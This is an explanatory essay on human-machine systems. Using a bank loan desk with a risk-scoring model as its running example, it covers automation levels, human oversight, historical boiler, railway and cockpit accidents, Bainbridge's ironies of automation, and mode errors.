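# Machine learning as a human-machine system: how failures arise between people and automated decision tools

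## What is a human-machine system, and where can it fail?

A human-machine system consists of people and machines that do one task together, and we judge it by their joint result. Examples include a pilot with an autopilot and a radiologist with software that marks suspicious spots on a scan. Engineers and psychologists have studied such systems since the Second World War, mostly in aircraft, ships and power plants. Organisations now use machine-learning models in the role that autopilots and plant controllers have long held, usually with a person assigned to watch or approve their output.

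Suppose a bank clerk decides on applications for small loans. The applicant fills in a form, and the bank's software adds a credit history and several months of account transactions. From this information, a machine-learned model, which is a program that gets its behaviour from past cases (here, earlier loans and whether they were repaid), produces a risk score from 0 to 100, where higher means riskier. The clerk sees the score beside the application and presses "approve" or "decline".

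Control engineering has names for the parts of this system. The process is the lending, in which money goes out and most of it comes back. The form and the credit file are sensors because they bring facts about the applicant into the system. The model is the automation, a machine that does sensing, analysis, decision-making or action that a person used to do or could do. The clerk is the operator, the person who works with the automation, monitors it or can overrule it. A clerk who checks each output before it takes effect is also a reviewer. The interface is everything through which information and instructions pass between the clerk and the model, including the score, its colour, the buttons and the box where the clerk must justify going against the score. Feedback is information about the results that lets somebody correct the next decision. It closes the control loop, in which someone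 or something senses, judges, acts and then senses what the action did.

Feedback at the loan desk is poor, partly because it is slow. An autopilot registers the effect of its last correction within a fraction of a second, whereas a bad loan takes months or years to go wrong, and the news may well reach a different department. The feedback is also lopsided. If the clerk approves someone who then defaults, the default eventually appears in the books, but if the clerk declines someone who would have repaid, there is no record of the mistake, so a clerk could keep making it for a whole career without finding out.

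The loop can also fail when every part of it works. An accurate model and a careful clerk will still produce bad loans if the screen doesn't make clear whether a score of 80 means safe or risky.

### Supervising instead of doing

Suppose the bank now lets the software approve small loans on its own whenever the score is low, and the clerk only watches the flow of loans and adjusts the limits. The clerk's job is now supervisory control, which means setting goals for automation and watching it instead of doing the task by hand. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, traces the term to an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general instructions, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary.

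They give a strict and a broad definition. In the strict sense, the computer closes a loop through its own sensors and actuators and can respond to new information with only blanket authorisation from the supervisor, as in the automatic approval of small loans. In the broad sense, the computer need only process data for display, as with the risk score on the clerk's screen, or convert a person's commands into detailed actions. The two can look alike to the supervisor because in both cases everything arrives through the computer.

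A human-machine system doesn't need a sophisticated machine. A simple example is a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button, which overrides the automatic closing.

Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it and making small adjustments, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. Monitoring and adjusting repeat quickly, intervention leads to new instructions more slowly, and learning feeds back into planning only at long intervals. Sheridan's *Automation* adds diagnosis as a separate step between monitoring and intervening. This makes sense at the bank, where a supervisor who notices that approvals have jumped still has to work out whether the economy, the applicants or the model has changed, because each calls for a different response.

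In this cycle, the supervisor's work becomes intermittent and involves more thinking than perceiving and handling. Nobody can follow every event in a complex system, so the supervisor depends on the interface to show the right facts at the right moment.

### How much to automate, and which part

Calling a task "automated" doesn't specify which part of it is automated, or to what degree. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, introduced a ten-point scale of automation that researchers still use. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated it in 2000 roughly as follows.

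| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does it all |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its own program calls for it |
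| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The 2000 paper's larger contribution was to distinguish four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each can be automated to a different level. At the loan desk, the software gathers the credit file without help and does nearly all the analysis. The decision stays mostly with the clerk if the software shows only a score, but it is more automated if the software shows "recommend decline", even though the clerk presses the same buttons. Paying out the money may be entirely automatic.

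One small-business lender has tried human decisions, automated decisions and a combination of the two. According to *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026), its loan officers decided alone from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, the system has recommended whether to approve each loan, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term, but the officer decides and can approve a loan the system would reject. The lender brought people back partly to reach clients for whom "soft" information, the kind that does not fit on a form, might matter more.

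### In the loop and on the loop

Policy documents reduce all this to two phrases, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". A human in the loop approves each output before it takes effect, as at level 5 or below. A human on the loop watches while the automation acts and can step in, as at level 6 and some of the levels above it. In a military example in *Principles into Practice*, a pilot in the loop explicitly authorises each stage of an engagement, while a person on the loop monitors the engagement and can override the automation.

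Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, notes that "human in the loop" generally conveys some degree of direct human involvement. The paper also notes that US nuclear policy relies on the phrase when it forbids agencies to use AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. An EU expert group, as reported in *Human Agency and Oversight*, defines "in the loop" as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle, and adds that this is often neither possible nor desirable. The meaning of "on the loop" varies even more. For Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, a person on the loop looks at totals over time, such as how often the system raises alerts, and retunes the system. The term thus covers two very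 different jobs, vetoing a decision within ten seconds and reading a monthly chart. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), distinguishes more usefully between real-time oversight of single outputs and systemic oversight of how a model behaves over many cases.

Neither phrase describes what the person contributes. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), argues that a decision is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. The EDPS therefore wants organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it ran on its own. If a loan clerk approves every low score, the loan desk is nominally at level 5 but operates near level 7.

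### What a learned model changes

Most of these ideas come from work on machines that engineers programmed. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) contrast that kind of automation, whose fixed rules and logic people could read and rewrite, with systems that derive their decisions from data. This change has at least four consequences for the person using the system.

A learned model has no written specification of its behaviour. A programmed credit rule, by contrast, might decline anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income. The clerk can read that rule, and if the program approves someone at 45 per cent, it has a fault that a programmer can find. A learned model has a training procedure and a measured accuracy on test cases, but neither specifies what should happen to a particular applicant. The difference is one of degree, since a learned scorecard with a dozen weights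 fits on a page, while a neural network with millions of them does not.

A machine learning model makes errors at some rate even when it is working as built, so a model that misjudges 6 per cent of applicants has no broken part to replace. Retraining it to correct one mistake may create others. Operators also find these errors harder to notice than a jammed valve or a dead display, because nothing looks wrong.

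The machine's behaviour can also change. Gaube and colleagues list model drift, a change in a model's effectiveness over time, among the main difficulties of overseeing AI. Drift can set in when the applicants change and the model stays the same. An update changes the model itself, and can alter the scores overnight with no visible change on the screen. The clerk's mental model, the picture of what the machine is doing and will do next, is then out of date.

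Finally, the output can look confident when it is wrong. An ordinary scoring model returns a number for any application it can process, however little the applicant resembles the people in its training data. A score of 12 for a freelancer who arrived in the country last year looks the same as a score of 12 for a salaried worker who has been a customer for twenty years. As the EDPS points out, such systems often cannot detect when a case is beyond their competence, and even one that detects high uncertainty may continue unless its designers built in a way to refer the case to a person.

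### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

If errors come as rates, someone has to choose which errors to accept. Suppose the bank's software flags every applicant whose score reaches a threshold. A miss is a real problem that the system does not flag, in this case an applicant who goes on to default. A false alarm is a flag where there is no problem, in this case on an applicant who would have repaid. The following invented figures illustrate the choice for 1,000 applicants, of whom 50 would default.

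| Flag scores from | Defaulters flagged | Misses | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 40% |
| 50 | 35 | 15 | 140 | 20% |
| 30 | 45 | 5 | 405 | 10% |

All three rows use the same model. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both would require a better model or better data.

Which row is best depends on what the errors cost. If the bank refuses everyone it flags, flagging an applicant is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, where *p* is the chance that the applicant defaults, *M* is the cost of a miss and *F* is the cost of a false alarm. This is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a default costs ten times as much as a lost good customer, the bank should refuse anyone whose risk exceeds one in eleven, about 9 per cent. In the table, 15 of the 125 applicants who score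 between 50 and 69 would default, or 12 per cent, so the bank should refuse them. Of the 275 who score between 30 and 49, 10 would default, under 4 per cent, so they should get their loans. The right threshold is therefore 50. If a default cost only five times as much as a lost good customer, the bank should refuse only applicants whose risk exceeds about 17 per cent, and the right threshold would be 70.

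That sum leaves out the effect on the clerk. Where a person checks each flag, every false alarm takes up their time and makes them trust the next flag less. The share of flags that are false depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common the problem is. At the threshold of 50, one flag in five is right when 5 per cent of people default. If only 1 per cent defaulted, and the model were exactly as good at telling defaulters from the rest, fewer than one flag in twenty would be right.

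### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described how people interact with automation in four terms that the field still uses: use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring and skewed decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. They name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and these often occur because whoever set the alarm threshold ignored the base rate.

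Abuse occurs when designers automate a function, and managers install the result, without regard to how it affects human performance. The operator is left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do, and Lisanne Bainbridge had argued in 1983 that these tend to be the hard ones. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, which is a reason to be wary of accident reports that examine only the operator's actions.

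What pushes an operator towards misuse or disuse is often a wrong estimate of the machine. Sheridan and Hennessy had already observed that behaviour follows how trustworthy a system seems, whatever its real reliability. But a clerk with a perfectly fair estimate can still fail for lack of time, practice or authority. At the loan desk, the failures between person and machine take six main forms:

- Misreading the machine: the clerk takes a score of 30 to mean a 30 per cent chance of default, when it is only a rank.
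- Not checking it: after hundreds of sensible scores, the clerk stops opening the applicant's file.
- Ignoring it: after dozens of false alarms, the clerk clicks the warning away, including the one that was right.
- Taking over too late: the scoring system breaks down on a busy day, and the clerk has not judged an application unaided for two years.
- Combining judgements badly: the clerk overrules the score in the cases where it was right and follows it where it was wrong, so that the pair does worse than the model alone.
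- Leaving responsibility unclear: the bank holds that the clerk decided, the clerk holds that the system did, and the applicant has nobody to appeal to.

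## How have people and powered machines failed together since the steam engine?

For more than two hundred years, people have argued about who is to blame for accidents with powered machines. One side says the operator made a mistake, and the other says the designers built a machine that made the mistake likely. In the nineteenth century, operators and owners got most of the blame. During the Second World War, psychologists began to trace "pilot errors" to the cockpit, and by the 1980s the argument had moved on to how designers divide a task between people and machines.

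### Steam boilers

James Watt's engines used steam at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have given more power at lower cost, but Watt opposed it because it made explosions more likely. After Watt's patent expired in 1800, Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States built high-pressure engines anyway.

One of Trevithick's boilers exploded at Greenwich on 8 September 1803. The historian Richard Hills, quoted in *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005), calls it "the usual tale". The boy in charge of the engine had gone fishing for eels, and the labourer who shut it down in his absence did not release the safety valve. The valve was meant to let steam out when the pressure got too high, but it was apparently being held shut, so the steam had nowhere to go once the engine stopped. The boy and the labourer contributed to the explosion, but so did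 an arrangement that relied on one trained boy never leaving his post and on a valve that anyone could disable.

Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who works on safety, recounted the history of steam boilers in an early 1990s article, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Under public pressure, makers fitted safety valves and lead plugs meant to melt when a boiler overheated, yet explosions kept increasing. Leveson says this happened partly because engineers did not understand what went on inside a boiler until well after 1850. They also assumed that owners and operators would behave rationally and capably, but most tenders had little training and could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices. Critics rarely blamed the engineers who designed the engines.

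The tenders' instruments were poor too. They judged the water level with gauge cocks, small taps at different heights on the boiler. Opening one should show whether there is water or steam at that height. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, began a six-year study of explosions with the first US government grant for technological research. Its investigators found that the cocks did not show the true level and that a glass tube was much more reliable, as long as it stayed free of sediment. In a mariners' forum thread named after Leveson's article, *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, one user quotes this finding from the historian J. G. Burke. Another suggests that the cocks were misleading because very hot water flashes into steam as it leaves the tap, and only an experienced tender can tell it from steam that was already there.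 A tender could therefore check the level conscientiously and still let the boiler run low.

The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097 between 1816 and 1848. Congress passed its first law on the problem in 1838. The law made it easier for victims to sue owners but set no criteria for inspecting boilers and no qualifications for engineers. Legislators relied on the owners' self-interest to make boilers safe, and explosions did not decline. A much stricter law in 1852 limited the pressure, required yearly tests and licensed engineers. It also required one safety valve to be locked so that the crew could not override it, instead of just urging them not to.

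Leveson credits the 1852 law with correcting the problem on steamboats, which is too generous. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and more than a thousand people died. The law also did not cover locomotives or factory boilers. Britain enforced high standards late in the century, and by 1905 boiler explosions killed only 14 people there, against 383 in the United States. The American population was about twice as large, so the death rate per head was roughly fourteen times as high. A proper comparison would also need the number of boilers in each country, which Leveson does not give. Even so, it is hard to attribute so large a gap to less skilled American boiler operators.

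Leveson told this history as a warning about software, and the part about operators carries over well. Someone asked to check data on a screen and press Enter will, after enough uneventful checks, learn to press Enter several times in quick succession. The engineering part carries over less well. Boilers burst when the metal is too weak for the pressure, so an inspector can test one by filling it with water at more than its working pressure. A second valve helps because two valves seldom jam at once. Software does not corrode, and every copy contains the same design errors. Some engineers borrow a method from hardware and have several teams write the same program, then take the majority answer. Leveson criticises this because experiments cast doubt on the assumption that the versions fail independently. The comparison is still useful as a warning against removing a physical safeguard because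 the new control seems reliable, as the makers of the Therac-25 radiation machine did before it gave patients massive overdoses.

### Railway couplers

American railway companies had a similar dispute with their brakemen. To join two cars with a link-and-pin coupler, a brakeman stood between them as they rolled together, guided an iron link into a socket and dropped a pin through the link. If he mistimed this, he could lose a finger, a hand or his life. Managers blamed the injuries on carelessness, and courts often held that workers had accepted the danger when they took the job.

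Eli Janney had already patented a safer coupler in 1873, which locked when the cars met. But new couplers cost money, and because companies hauled one another's cars, a railway gained little by changing alone. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required couplers that locked automatically and that workers could release without stepping between the cars. It also barred companies from arguing that a worker hurt by a non-compliant car had accepted the risk. The rule took full effect in 1900. Coupling casualties fell from nearly 11,000 in 1892 to a little over 2,000 in 1902, even though the workforce grew. Greater care by brakemen is unlikely to explain a drop that large.

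### The wartime cockpit

The boiler and coupler laws changed many things at once. Aircraft gave investigators a cleaner comparison, because similar crews flew aeroplanes with different controls.

Roscoe (1997) describes the best-known case in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*. In 1943 Alphonse Chapanis, the only psychologist at the Wright Field air base in Ohio, investigated why pilots and copilots of the P-47, B-17 and B-25 so often retracted the wheels after landing when they meant to retract the flaps, the movable wing panels that add lift at low speed. He noticed that the two controls were side by side and were usually identical switches or nearly identical levers. On the C-47 transport the controls were apart and worked differently, and copilots never made the mistake. As a quick fix, mechanics attached a small rubber-tyred wheel to the wheel control and a wedge to the flap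 control, so that crews could tell them apart by touch. Crews of the modified aircraft stopped retracting their wheels on the ground, and after the war manufacturers worldwide adopted the shapes.

Roscoe wrote largely from memory, half a century later, and gives no counts to support "never" and "stopped". The reasoning is still better than in most accident inquiries, because it compares similar crews using different levers, and then the same aircraft before and after a cheap change.

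In 1945 the air force set up a psychology branch at Wright Field under Paul Fitts. Until then, according to Fitts's *Psychological Research on Equipment Design* (1947), psychologists had mostly studied how to select and train men for existing equipment. Fitts and Richard Jones now collected accounts of errors from pilots. One study covered 460 errors in operating controls (The Mobility Forum, *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer*, 2022). A postwar newspaper report breaks down the errors in an unnamed air force study that appears to be this one. Half were substitutions, in which the pilot operated the wrong control. Confusing flaps with wheels accounted for one error in eight. Nearly a fifth of the errors were adjustments, such as moving a control too far or too slowly, and nearly another fifth were simple forgetting. In the rest, the pilot moved a control the wrong way, moved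 it by accident or could not reach it. The newspaper nevertheless headlined the story *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*.

The companion study, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (Fitts and Jones, 1947), covered 270 errors in reading instruments and signals. Fitts and Jones asked pilots to describe in detail an error they had made or seen someone else make. They interviewed fifty pilots individually, recording every word on magnetic wire, and fifty more in groups of five to ten. They also received 524 printed forms, 187 of which contained a usable account. All reports were anonymous. *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design* (Fitts, 1949) calls this approach the critical-incident technique.

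| Type of error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading an instrument with several pointers, or a pointer and a numbered window | 48 | 18% |
| Reversal: reading a direction backwards, so that the correction makes things worse | 47 | 17% |
| Misunderstanding hand signals, warning signals or radio signals | 37 | 14% |
| Being unable to see the markings clearly | 37 | 14% |
| Mistaking one instrument for another, or failing to find it | 36 | 13% |
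| Trusting an instrument that was not working | 25 | 9% |
| Misreading the scale | 15 | 6% |
| Believing a bodily illusion over the instruments | 14 | 5% |
| Forgetting to check an instrument | 11 | 4% |

The most common single mistake, described by 36 pilots, was misreading the altimeter by exactly 1,000 feet. The instrument had to cover about 40,000 feet in steps of 20, or some 2,000 distinct readings, on a dial less than three inches wide, so its makers used three pointers. The large one went round once every 1,000 feet. It therefore stood in the same place at 800, 1,800 and 2,800 feet, and the pilot had to read the thousands from a smaller pointer. Most pilots who made the mistake thought they were higher than they were. One B-29 bomber pilot, practising landings at night, flew the whole approach 1,000 feet too low. The plane hit the ground short of the runway, but by luck it struck an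 open field, bounced and stayed airborne.

Instruments with a numbered window had a related fault. The number moved continuously, so near the end of each turn the next number was more visible than the correct one. A pilot could then read 1,850 revolutions per minute as 2,850.

These studies don't show how often pilots made each error. They include only errors that somebody noticed, survived and remembered, and Fitts and Jones suspected that misread instruments often went unnoticed. The two psychologists also assumed from the start that design caused the errors. A collection of errors could not prove this, but the pattern does support it. First pilots, not trainees, made 125 of the 230 errors for which the report gives the person's role. And 36 people described a mistake of exactly the same size, for which the dial is a more plausible cause than 36 separate lapses of attention.

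*Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) applied the classifications of control errors and instrument errors to flying, driving and using computers. The control categories carried over well, with very similar errors in cars and computers, but the instrument categories did not generalise as well.

Fitts also gave a statistical reason for working on the human link first. If the errors of the person and the machine are unrelated, the total error of the system is

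*total error* = √(*human error*² + *machine error*²).

Suppose the person contributes an error of 50 and the machine an error of 10, for a total of about 51. A perfect machine would reduce the total by only 2 per cent, to 50, whereas halving the human error would reduce it to about 27. "Human error" here includes errors caused by the altimeter's bad dial, since they appear only when somebody reads it.

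### Fitts's list

If people and machines have different weaknesses, an obvious next step is to give each the work it does better. In 1951 Fitts and colleagues drew up a list for this purpose while planning research on air traffic control.

| People do better at | Machines do better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
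| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

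Some entries on the list are out of date. Machines now store far more than any person can, and much of machine learning is used for pattern recognition. Updating the list would not answer a deeper objection from the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan, who argued in 1963 that people and machines are complementary and that comparing them item by item is a mistake. Comparing abilities this way means assuming that each task would stay the same when the tasks around it moved to the machine.

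A loan desk that followed the list would give routine applications to the model and difficult ones to the clerk. But the clerk learned to recognise a strange application by reading hundreds of ordinary ones. Without ordinary applications to read, the clerk finds the difficult ones harder, and the next clerk never gets that training.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses automation in industrial plants, with examples from aircraft. It begins with designers, who may see operators as unreliable and inefficient and want to eliminate them. The first irony is that designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble in operation. The second is that designers who try to eliminate operators still leave them the tasks that were too hard to automate, an arbitrary collection that operators get little support in doing.

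The low opinion of operators was doubtful. Leveson cites an air force study of 681 in-flight emergencies in which crews recovered from equipment and maintenance faults 659 times and made only 10 errors. Accident files leave out nearly all of these recoveries. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, many people again blamed the operators, though a presidential commission traced the operators' errors to basic design flaws.

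The operator is left mainly to monitor the process and take over when needed. Bainbridge discusses taking over first. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, making the output swing around the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice when taking over. A novice also cannot tell whether a swing comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal.

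Operators also lose knowledge they don't use often. They come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing the results, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not be able to match. An operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who has to take over from automation at once has no time to do this.

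Bainbridge, citing wartime research on watchkeeping, argues that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on something where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the machine, and someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Managers sometimes require operators to log readings by hand so that they look at the dials, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

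The last step is the most serious for anyone who relies on human review. The organisation installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, using more information at greater speed, but now asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot follow the calculation in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" and asks why human judgement that was not good enough to make the decision should be good enough to accept or reject one.

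A plant manager might question the word "impossible", with some reason. The argument holds where the computer has all the relevant information and the operator has nothing to add. A loan officer who has met the applicant has information the model lacks, and can catch some of its errors without being the better judge overall. Bainbridge's paper also argues from other people's studies and gives almost no numbers, so it does not show how large any of these effects are.

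The job is also bad for the person doing it. It is boring but carries great responsibility, and it gives them no chance to acquire or keep the abilities they need for it. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

### Bainbridge's remedies

More than half of Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is about what to do about the ironies, though retellings tend to leave that part out. Bainbridge did not want to abandon automation. The right remedy depends on how fast the process can fail, how much a shutdown costs and how often someone needs to step in.

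When someone has to take over from a machine, what matters most is how much time they have. If shutdown is simple and cheap, the machine should shut itself down. If the process can safely wait several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. If it fails within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. When the time available is between seconds and several minutes, operators can gain more of it with responses they have practised until they can do them without thinking, which requires frequent sessions on a realistic simulator.

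For monitoring, Bainbridge recommends:

- alarms for rare events, if necessary with alarms on the alarms, and some analysis of them, because a mass of flashing red lights confuses people;
- automation that fails obviously, since a controller that quietly compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control;
- separately wired displays for the most important readings, so that the operator does not lose them along with the computer;
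- where a person must check the computer's decisions in detail, a computer that decides by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient.

Organisations rarely want the last of these, since it gives up some of the speed or accuracy they bought the machine for. Bainbridge also rejects the popular idea of keeping operators alert by making the computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it.

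To preserve their skill, operators could control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Bainbridge writes that they must have simulator practice instead "if this suggestion is laughable". A crude simulator is enough to teach basic plant behaviour, but fast and accurate reactions need a realistic one. Neither can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training should teach general strategies for solving problems. Written procedures can't cover unforeseen faults either, and Bainbridge finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. The most successful automation, which hardly ever needs a person, may therefore require the most spending on training.

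In the remaining proposals, the person keeps working and the computer helps. People working by hand often correct their own slips within seconds because they see the result. They make the same slips when setting up automatic equipment but get no such feedback, so designers should build it in. Computer help also improves performance only under some conditions. In one study that Bainbridge cites, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but in a busier cockpit simulator they did better with an autopilot. In another, computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. However the work is divided, the operator has to know which tasks the computer is handling and how, as in any team.

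In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) revisited the paper three decades later and used case studies from three fields to identify where its ironies persist.

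## Why do operators misread what the machine is doing?

Bainbridge's condition that operators must know which tasks the computer is handling, and how, is hard to meet because operators cannot see the machine's internal state. They act on a mental model built from training, the interface and their memory of the last instruction they gave. They misread the machine when its state changes and their mental model does not. If the interface shows the change clearly, they can correct their mental model at once. Otherwise they make decisions that would have been sensible in the machine's previous state.

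Wartime pilots who raised the wheels instead of the flaps had picked the wrong lever. With modern automation, people often use the control they meant to use but get an unexpected result, because the same control can do different things depending on the system's state.

### Mode errors

A mode is a machine state that determines what an input does, as caps lock determines whether a letter key types a capital. In a mode error, a person acts as if the machine were in one mode when it is in another. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, point out that this requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine in which the same action has different effects, so it makes little sense to attribute the error to either alone.

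Researchers first studied mode errors in word processors and similar devices, which changed mode only when somebody pressed a key. Aircraft automation also changes mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude or when the pilot's settings would make it fly dangerously slowly. A pilot can therefore end up in the wrong mode without touching anything, and may then err by failing to act. For this reason, Sarter and Woods speak of mode awareness, the ability to track and anticipate the automation's behavior.

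The crash of an Airbus A320 short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990 illustrates how operators can misread what automation is doing. The pilot selected a lower altitude, which is normally harmless. But because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude, this also switched the automation into "open descent", a mode that idles the engines and ignores any altitude limits in the flight plan. The crew found out ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines idling. The pilot probably did not know about the 200-foot condition at that moment, though this is an inference.

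### A button with two meanings

The defect is easier to see in a simple invented example than in a cockpit. Suppose a bank's software automatically approves small loans up to a daily limit, and a clerk controls it with one button.

| State | Display | What pressing the button does |
|---|---|---|
| Running within the limit | RUNNING | Pauses the software |
| Paused by the clerk | PAUSED | Resumes, within the limit |
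| Paused because it reached the limit | PAUSED | Resumes, with no limit |
| Running with no limit | NO LIMIT | Pauses the software at the limit |

The software has four states, but the display has only three labels. The software moves from the first state to the third without action by the clerk. A clerk who comes back from lunch, sees PAUSED and assumes that a colleague paused the software will press the button to resume. If the software had instead reached its limit, pressing the button makes the bank lend without a limit. The clerk could not have predicted which result would follow. The label then changes to NO LIMIT, but a clerk who is sure of the result may not look at it.

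Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, who developed mathematical methods for checking interfaces, proposed a test of whether an interface is adequate. The designer first sorts the machine's states into groups that the operator must tell apart to do the task. The interface, together with the manual and the training, is adequate if the operator can always tell which group the machine is in now and which it will enter next. Two states that look the same to the operator must therefore belong to the same group, and the same action must take both to the same group.

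The bank's display fails this test if the task is to keep lending within the limit, because the same press from PAUSED can lead to either of two groups. It passes if the task is only to tell callers whether the bank is currently approving loans, since the bank approves none in either paused state. An interface can therefore hide a lot, as long as the task doesn't depend on what it hides.

The bank could repair the design by adding a label, LIMIT REACHED. It could also require a separate, deliberate action to lift the limit, so that the button only resumes lending within the limit. The second repair is better because it works even when nobody reads the label. It also follows Sarter and Woods's first recommendation, to have fewer and simpler modes.

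The test shows only that the information is available. A person may still fail to notice it or work out what it means. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) addresses part of this gap by treating an operator's knowledge as what the display shows plus what the operator infers from it. It limits the number of inferences because people under time pressure cannot follow a long chain. A clerk who saw RUNNING turn to PAUSED without touching the button could infer that the software had reached its limit, but a clerk who was at lunch could not. Moses and Shamo require that what the operator believes is true and that the operator can always recognise when the system is behaving wrongly. Many warning lights fail the second requirement. When a car's brake-fluid light is off, for example, the driver cannot tell whether there is enough fluid or the light is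 broken.

### What pilots know about their autopilots

To find out how large the gap is among professionals, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a Boeing 737-300 simulator for 60 minutes. Fourteen had experience with computerised cockpits, averaging about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training on the aircraft. The pilots carried out tasks and answered questions during the flight, with an instructor in the other seat.

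Most of the operators handled routine work, such as changing the route, without difficulty. They did much worse on questions about what the automation would do in less common situations.

| Task | Pilots who got it right |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots | 4 of 20 |
| Predict both mode labels that appear during take-off | 5 of 20 |
| Give the altitude at which the go-around mode becomes available | 5 of 20 |
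| Name all three ways to leave the approach mode | 3 of 20 |
| Explain how the system holds speed in one type of automatic descent | 9 of 20 |

Answers to the take-off question revealed a potential mode error. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which sets engine power, pushes the throttle levers forward again if the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot must disconnect it. Above 64 knots, the levers stay where the pilot puts them. Sixteen pilots described pulling the levers back and braking, which would work at 70 knots but not at 40. Of the four who disconnected the autothrottle, one did so only because it seemed to be standard procedure. Some of the sixteen could explain the modes correctly afterwards, so they had the knowledge but did not apply it when they needed it.

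The simulator operator also cut the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at the instrument that had stopped showing the guidance marks.

Experience helped less than one might expect, as the experienced pilots did clearly better than the trainees on only three tasks. This makes sense if ordinary flights seldom expose the gaps in a pilot's mental model. The study was small, the pilots were volunteers, and most of the results are answers to questions, not actions in an emergency. Two pilots said they would have held the levers back by hand in any case, which may be true.

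### Automation surprises

Earl Wiener, who studied the first computerised airliner cockpits, observed that pilots kept asking three questions about the automation: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? Sarter and Woods added a fourth, how in the world did we get into that mode? An operator with an accurate mental model of the automation would rarely need to ask these questions.

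Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, use the term "automation surprise" for when the automation does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something they did expect. The mismatch begins before the crew notices it, perhaps with a wrong entry or an automatic mode change. Crews usually discover it when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from the automation's status displays, so they have less time to recover.

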